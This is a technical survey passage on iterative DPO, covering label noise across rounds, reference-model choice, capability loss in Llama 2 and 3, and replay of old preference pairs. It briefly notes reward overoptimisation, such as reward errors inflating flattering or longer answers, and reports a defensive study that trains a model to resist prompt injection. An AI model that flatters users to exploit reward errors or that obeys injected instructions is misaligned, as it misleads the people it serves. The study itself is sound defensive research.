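Iterative DPO changes both the responses and the source of the labels. Zhang and colleagues separated these two changes by running it twice on the same original comparisons, once with a separate preference model labelling the new responses and once with labels from the policy's own implicit reward. Both versions ran for three rounds, each with new prompts and newly generated pairs.

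Labels from the separate model led to a win rate of 72.69%, and labels from the implicit reward to 66.76%, compared with 63.26% for ordinary DPO on the original pairs. New responses therefore helped even with the weaker labels, but about six of the nine points gained came from using a separate model. Using the separate model's probabilities as soft labels in each round raised the win rate further, to 74.25%.

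This fits the earlier finding that explicit reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses than DPO's implicit reward does. It also supports the general idea behind the Llama 3 rule, because it shows that the same human comparisons can improve the policy more when they are first used to train a reward model. But the experiment was small, with fewer than 5,000 training prompts, and the original pairs weren't several rounds old.

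Regeneration also takes more computing time. Three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 hours for ordinary DPO and 1.55 hours for relabelling the original pairs with soft labels. Relabelling achieved half of the gain and added less than half as much time as iterative DPO.

### How errors carry over from round to round

When a reward model labels the new pairs, its mistakes become training data. For example, Dong and colleagues' reward model slightly favoured longer responses, and their policy's responses became much longer. A response often gets an extreme score partly because of an error, so choosing the best and worst of several responses can make such mistakes more common in the data, by the same process that causes overoptimisation.

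To test how bad this can get, Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the labels in the original comparisons. The table gives average win rates in per cent.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | DPO with soft labels | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

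With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but fell behind soft labels. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO made the policy worse in every round, and the final responses beat those of the starting model only 17% of the time. Ordinary DPO had a weak but useful signal because more than half of the original labels were right, while iterative DPO relied entirely on a preference model that had learned very little. Before regenerating pairs, a developer should check the reward model against new human labels on the policy's current responses.

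#### The choice of reference model

Errors can also build up through the reference model. Suppose that in round $i$, DPO fits a reward $r_i$ perfectly. If the developer always uses the original model $\pi_0$ as the reference, as Xiong and colleagues did, the policy after $k$ rounds depends only on the latest reward:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}$$

If each round instead takes the previous policy as its reference, the rewards add up:

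$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y)\right)$$

Suppose the reward model consistently scores flattering answers 0.2 points too high. If the reference stays fixed and $\beta = 0.1$, this error makes them $e^2 \approx 7$ times more likely relative to other answers, however many rounds there are. With a moving reference, the factor after three rounds is $e^6 \approx 400$. The useful part of the reward adds up in the same way, so a moving reference can also bring faster progress. Errors that vary at random from round to round partly cancel out.

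*TPMM-DPO* shows how a moving reference behaves with noisy labels. The researchers randomly reversed some labels in its three-round loop. The table gives the percentage win rate against the model before DPO. In the last column, the reference for later rounds was a weighted average of the parameters of all policies so far, with weights learned from preference data.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with an averaged reference |
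|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Without noise, every round helped. With only 10% of the labels reversed, the third round undid part of the second round's gain, and the win rate on prompts from another dataset fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. The averaged reference prevented this decline. It also raised the win rate by about 7 points when there was no noise, so it must do more than limit the build-up of wrong labels, possibly because averaging keeps the reference closer to the original model. The researchers didn't compare it with the simplest alternative, a reference that never changed.

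#### Training on old pairs in steps

A developer could also use old pairs in earlier training steps, without generating anything new. In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) split a fixed preference dataset into two parts. They ran DPO on the first part, then continued on the second, using the policy from the first step as the new reference model. Their 10.7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.31 on four benchmarks, compared with 72.67 when they trained it on all the data at once.

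The improvement depended on how they divided the data. The first part was a dataset of about 12,000 pairs that the starting model already ranked fairly well, and the second was a harder set of about 60,000. When they split the combined data at random instead, the average score was 72.56, no better than ordinary DPO, so training in steps was not enough by itself. They didn't report results for the reverse order, so the improvement may have come from starting with easy pairs or from ending with the larger dataset. Most of the improvement came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

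This suggests that a developer with several batches might benefit from training on older pairs first and the newest last. Llama 2's early batches contained more pairs with an obvious winner, so ordering pairs by age might also order them from easy to hard. But Kim and colleagues' two datasets weren't successive batches from one project, and neither contained outdated labels.

Kim and colleagues' results also show a risk in training on the same pairs more than once. For the second dataset, they measured the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The average difference was −38.6 for the original model, −25.1 after the first step, and +84.4 after the model had trained on those pairs. They take the last figure as a sign of overfitting.

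If such a model then became both the policy and the reference for another round on the same pairs, all the log-ratios would start again at zero, and the DPO loss would favour widening gaps that were already too large. Suppose nine out of ten annotators preferred one response, and each of three rounds fitted that preference fully. The final policy would behave as if more than 99.8% of annotators had preferred it. When the reference changes between rounds, cumulative data makes this more likely because the first batch is reused in every round. Restarting from a model that hasn't been trained on the pairs avoids the problem.

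## Keeping every capability covered across rounds

Reusing old pairs can make a policy overfit to them, but training only on recent material can make it lose skills that the material doesn't contain. Llama 2's developers saw this loss of skills.

### How Llama 2 got worse at rhyme

*Llama 2* describes five successive versions of its chat model, V1 to V5, trained on human feedback. Up to V3, the developers limited rejection sampling to responses from the preceding version, so V3 trained only on V2's responses. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme.

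For later versions, the developers brought back the best samples from all earlier rounds. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they publish no figures. The size of the original loss is also unknown, because they noticed it by reading the model's poems.

The developers don't know why it happened. If the reward model had scored rhyming poems much higher, choosing the highest-scoring of several poems should have made rhymes more common in each round. Either the reward model gave rhyme too little weight, or finetuning on other kinds of prompt changed how the model wrote poems. Either way, training the reward model on every batch so far wasn't enough to preserve the skill.

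These samples were finetuning examples, not DPO pairs. An old sample is useful for finetuning as long as it is still a good response, so the repair doesn't show that old DPO pairs would have worked as well. Still, it shows that a model can improve overall while losing a narrow capability, which a developer who watches only average scores could easily miss.

### The newest batch for each capability

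Llama 3's developers chose DPO pairs from the "latest batches from various capabilities", which partly guards against leaving out capabilities that the newest round doesn't cover. "Latest" could mean the newest round overall or the newest batch for each capability. In an invented example, annotators compare general English responses in every round, code up to round 4, and Hindi only in rounds 1 and 3. In round 5, the first reading gives only general English data, while the second also includes code from round 4 and Hindi from round 3.

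| Capability | Single newest batch | Newest batch for each capability |
|---|---|---|
| General English | Round 5 | Round 5 |
| Code | No pairs | Round 4 |
| Hindi | No pairs | Round 3 |

Using the newest batch for each capability keeps code and Hindi in the DPO data, but the Hindi responses come from a model two rounds older than the one that wrote the English responses.

How much the rule protects depends on how finely the developer divides the capabilities. Poetry would probably count as general English, so a new English batch with no poems would satisfy the rule. If all languages other than English form one category, a new German batch could replace the last Hindi one. Llama 3's developers trained a classifier to sort their data into broad topics, such as mathematical reasoning, and narrow ones, such as geometry and trigonometry. They don't say they used these labels to choose DPO pairs,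 but such labels would let a developer look for gaps within a category.

Most of their preference data was general English, which includes factual questions and precise instructions. The finetuning data was spread more widely.

| Capability | Share of preference comparisons | Share of finetuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Coding | 6.93% | 14.89% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
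| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Exam-like questions | No separate category | 8.14% |
| Long context | No separate category | 0.11% |

The preference shares cover all the comparisons, and the developers don't publish the mix used for DPO. If a DPO set had 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, about 520 would be multilingual. An equal split among the seven targeted languages would give each about 74. Dropping even one old batch could remove most of the Thai pairs.

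Coding's share of the finetuning data was about twice its share of the preference data, and for reasoning and tools the finetuning share was more than three times as large. A skill with few preference pairs can therefore still get plenty of training before DPO. Non-English languages didn't benefit this way, since their share of the finetuning data was smaller than their share of the preference data.

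#### A skill with no DPO pairs

Long context, the ability to work with very long documents, is an exception. When the developers finetuned only on short examples, the model lost much of the long-context ability it had gained in pre-training. Mixing in 0.1% synthetic long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. For DPO, however, they used only short examples and saw no harm, as long as the finetuned model was already good with long documents. They suspect this was because DPO took fewer training steps than finetuning.

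This is the most direct evidence from Llama 3 against the need to cover every capability in DPO. But handling a long document mostly means finding and using information, and short DPO pairs don't discourage that. They could do more damage to a skill that conflicts with what they reward. For example, if annotators preferred cheerful answers in general English, DPO could make the model cheerful in situations that call for restraint.

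### Other protection for old skills

Llama 3's developers restarted from a pre-trained model in every round, so they had to teach the assistant's skills again each time. They did most of this before DPO, but some of their measures also affected the DPO pairs.

They looked for areas where the current model lagged and had annotators write harder prompts there. A developer has to notice a weakness before targeting it this way, which is harder for a skill like rhyming than for one measured by a benchmark.

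They trained a code expert by branching off the main pre-training run, continuing on a trillion tokens that were more than 85% code, and then applying their usual post-training with mostly coding data. They used it to collect better human comparisons for code and to generate the candidate responses to coding prompts in rejection sampling. For other skills, they could also sample from the checkpoint that was best at that skill instead of the best one overall. The code expert's responses, like the multilingual expert's, may be off-policy for the main model even if annotators compared them recently.

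The finetuning data preserved most of the old skills from round to round. For code alone, the developers generated over 2.7 million synthetic examples. They adjusted the mix of topics, difficulty and quality in every round, and trained several times on some of the best sources. Old preference judgements influenced finetuning less for some skills than for others. Rejection sampling supplied only 18.8% of the multilingual finetuning data, and the developers didn't use it for tool use because it brought no gain on their tests.

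Filtering can leave gaps in both old and new data. Llama 3's developers at first kept only coding responses that earlier Llama 3 models had judged both correct and well written. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter removed too many examples with difficult prompts. The developers then revised responses to some of the hardest prompts until they met the same criteria, which restored difficult examples to the data.

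Finally, the developers averaged model weights, which may have helped. If one of the models is better at code and another at conversation, the average may keep some of both strengths. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes related methods for limiting the skills lost in DPO. One trains two copies of a pre-trained model separately, the first by supervised finetuning and the second by DPO, then takes a weighted average of their parameters. Another merges models at every training step during DPO. Averaging can't supply a skill that none of the models has, though.

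| Measure | Effect before DPO | Effect within DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch for each capability | None | Keeps pairs for skills missing from the newest batch |
| Harder prompts in weak areas | Better data for the reward model and finetuning | New pairs in weak areas |
| Code expert | Better finetuning responses | Better responses to compare, though less on-policy |
| Broad finetuning data | Teaches old skills again | None directly, but the reference model starts with the skills |
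| Averaged models | Combines reward models or finetuned models | Combines policies after separate DPO runs |

### Missing data in a reward model

A reward model trained on every batch can still cover some skills poorly if annotators made few comparisons for them. An experiment by Bai and colleagues shows how much the mix of comparisons can matter when two goals conflict. Besides their helpfulness comparisons, they had 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses. They trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons in total, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%.

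Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when tested on the other kind. This makes sense if a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives a high score to any response that does what the user asks, even when the user wants help with a robbery. A reward model trained only on harmlessness may favour evasive answers to ordinary questions. So a gap in the data can make a reward model worse than guessing for the missing category, because rejection sampling or reinforcement learning would then select the responses that people reject.

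Mixtures avoided this, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

Most skills don't conflict in this way. When Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on a mixture of their own data and comparisons of summaries, the models judged each kind of data as well as models trained on that kind alone. They also applied reinforcement learning to models finetuned on Python, with little code in the comparisons or prompts. The 52-billion-parameter model got slightly better at writing short Python functions, but small models got worse. Like Llama 3's long-context result, this suggests that a large model can keep a skill through preference training that doesn't cover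 it.

Meta's separate helpfulness and safety reward models for *Llama 2* each saw some data of the other kind.

| Reward model | Training data | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy on Meta's safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness data, with equal parts of the remaining data drawn from Meta's safety data and public datasets | 63.2% | 62.8% |
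| Safety | 90% Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, 10% helpfulness data | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Neither Meta's safety model nor its helpfulness model fell below 50% accuracy on the other's comparisons. The safety model may have had an easier task than Anthropic's single-purpose models, because both responses were safe in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons, so the annotators' choice could depend on other qualities. Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety model's training data, which was still too little to make it a good judge of helpfulness. On helpfulness pairs with a clear winner, it was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. For a developer who pools old batches, a few old comparisons can therefore prevent the worst errors in a neglected skill without making the reward model reliable at judging that skill.

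### Missing data in DPO

The same conflict can arise in DPO. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one objective and then on another, with no pairs from the first in the second stage. Each stage continued from the previous policy and used it as the reference model. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights with about 1% as many parameters as the model.

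They tested four pairs of objectives in both orders. The first used the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and the second used ratings for verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2. The third used PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fourth used instruction following and honesty ratings from UltraFeedback, where good responses tend to score well on both.

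The table shows the share of test pairs where the policy favoured the chosen response more than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change. The third column shows how the first stage affected an objective it had no pairs for.

| First objective | Second objective | Second objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
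| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | 38.1% | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | 41.1% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 51.2% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence | Verbosity | 45.3% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness (PKU) | Helpfulness | 51.4% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Helpfulness (PKU) | Harmlessness | 73.5% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Instruction following | Honesty | 84.3% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
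| Honesty | Instruction following | 85.8% | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The third column is most relevant to developers who restart the policy in each round, as Llama 3's developers did, because a skill absent from that round's DPO data gets no direct DPO training. On HH-RLHF, training on one objective made the policy worse on the other, much as it did with Anthropic's reward models. On UltraFeedback, an objective with no pairs in the training data improved almost as much as the trained objective, or more. Whether a developer needs old pairs for a missing capability therefore depends on how that capability relates to those in the newest batch.

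The last two columns matter for a developer who continues training from the previous policy. On HH-RLHF, the policy lost two thirds of its gain in helpfulness after harmlessness training, and one third of its gain in harmlessness when the order was reversed. It lost none of its gain on the PKU harmlessness objective, probably because many of the PKU pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly dangerous answer, which gives a very strong signal.

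#### Which preferences the policy forgot

Average scores hid changes in opposite directions across many pairs. When Bhandari and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF helpfulness and then harmlessness, the policy's preference for the chosen response still grew stronger in 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. For PKU helpfulness, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses roughly doubled in the second stage, but the share of pairs above the original model's level fell by ten percentage points, which shows that large gains on some pairs can hide losses on many others.

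To find where the losses were, Bhandari and colleagues sorted the pairs by how strongly the policy favoured the chosen response after the first stage. They then subtracted the rejected response's average log-probability per token from the chosen response's and measured how much this difference changed in the second stage.

| First objective, then second | Weakest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest quarter |
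|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (PKU) | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| Honesty, then instruction following | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

In the first row, the policy lost most on the pairs it had ranked most confidently. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a change of −0.093 makes the chosen one about 11,000 times less likely relative to the rejected one. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the highest-scoring pairs at any moment tend to include some that scored high by chance and later fall back. But with the compatible objectives, the most confident pairs gained most. A developer therefore can't assume that well-learned preferences are safe, or that they will always be lost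 first.

The cause remains unclear. Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the first and second objectives at several points in the second stage. The cosine between them was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs. It would have been close to −1 if training on the second objective had directly undone the first. They suggest that the losses came from gradual drift or from no longer training on the old pairs. However, slightly opposed gradients can still do damage over hundreds of steps, and the cosine was slightly negative in both HH-RLHF runs.

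These scores come from ranking stored responses, so they don't measure how much worse the policy's own responses became. The experiment also didn't include a run on both objectives together, which would have shown how much of the loss old pairs could prevent.

Another way to limit forgetting is to leave out the new pairs that cause most of it. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which separate policies were trained on five groups of pairs, sorted by a risk score based on the reference model's probabilities. Training on the riskiest fifth caused a loss of 3.48 on general benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for the safest fifth, and improved alignment only about half as much. Removing the riskiest pairs could protect old skills without adding any old data.

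### Replaying old pairs

One direct remedy is replay, which comes from research on continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another. The developer stores some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, tested replay by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on six preference datasets in sequence, using supervised finetuning followed by DPO on each. In one version, stored samples made up 20% of the training data for each new task, and in another the model trained on all six tasks together. A language model scored the responses after the last task, and the table gives the scores in per cent.

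| Task, in training order | No replay | 20% replay | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General instructions | 34.7 | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| 2. Questions with human answers | 37.7 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| 3. Harmlessness | 50.2 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| 4. Helpfulness | 34.6 | 31.8 | 54.0 |
| 5. Safety | 43.1 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| 6. Truthfulness | 66.9 | 64.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 44.5 | 49.1 | 57.0 |

The first average is calculated from the six scores above it. Li and colleagues' summary gives 39.7, which doesn't match those scores. Replay recovered most of the loss on the two oldest tasks but did not improve helpfulness, where training on all the tasks together did far better. So a small sample of old pairs may be enough for one skill but not for another. Each task also included finetuning, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from DPO.

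Li and colleagues closed the remaining gap with two changes. They multiplied the DPO loss for each pair by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy's log-ratios assign to the annotator's choice. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9, so training concentrates on pairs the policy hasn't learned or has forgotten. After each task, they also removed small, noisy components from the weight update and halved the part that overlapped with earlier updates. Together, the two changes raised the average to 57.4. On its own, the loss change raised it by only 2.7 points, and the weight change by 6.5.

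A model trained with DPO may still lose earlier capabilities when old pairs are replayed. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. They trained it on nine kinds of attack one after another, with up to 60 stored pairs for replay. By the end, its success against earlier attacks had fallen by an average of 23 percentage points with DPO. With GRPO, which generated new responses to both old and new prompts, it had risen by 3 points.

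The choice of old examples mattered too. With GRPO, Sood and colleagues most often replayed the pairs where the model's preference for the safe response was weakest. Attacks then succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they chose old pairs at random. The experiment was small, with 30 updates for each kind of attack, and DPO might have done better with its own settings.

#### Old prompts with new responses

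The GRPO result suggests that old prompts may be worth keeping even when old responses aren't. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Forgetting*, using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle, one after another. In the replay runs, they replaced some of the new material with old material so training didn't get longer.

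| Training | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| New tasks only | 49.9% |
| New tasks, with old prompts and old responses | 47.5% |
| New tasks, with old prompts and new responses | 63.3% |
| All tasks together | 65.3% |

Replaying old responses worked slightly worse than no replay, while generating new responses to the old prompts worked almost as well as training on everything together. This supports the view that a policy learns better from its own current responses, even when the aim is to preserve an old skill. But the algorithm was designed for fresh responses, so stored ones may do less harm with DPO.

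Across five sequences of text and image tasks, replaying prompts also raised final accuracy by 6.4 points on average, almost entirely because the model learned the later tasks better, which was unexpected. Training on new tasks alone had reduced accuracy on earlier ones by only 2.5 points, and replay made this forgetting slightly worse. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to reasoning skills that the tasks share, though preferences such as tone may have less in common.

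A developer can apply the same idea to DPO by generating new pairs for neglected skills. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "Rehearsal DPO" dataset built to restore abilities that had weakened during earlier training. Its developers took prompts for mathematics, safety, instructions, science and other languages from public Nemotron datasets, and several open models each wrote a new response. The response that a judge ranked highest became the chosen one. If the model in training ranked third or lower, its response became the rejected one, which kept that half of the pair on-policy. Otherwise, the second-best response became the rejected one. CharacterFlywheel's team instead reused the Llama 3.1 pairs unchanged.

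In the invented example, the developer could generate new pairs from round 3's Hindi prompts, so DPO would cover Hindi without using responses two rounds old. These pairs would be only as good as the reward model's judgement of Hindi, which was a weak point in CharacterFlywheel.
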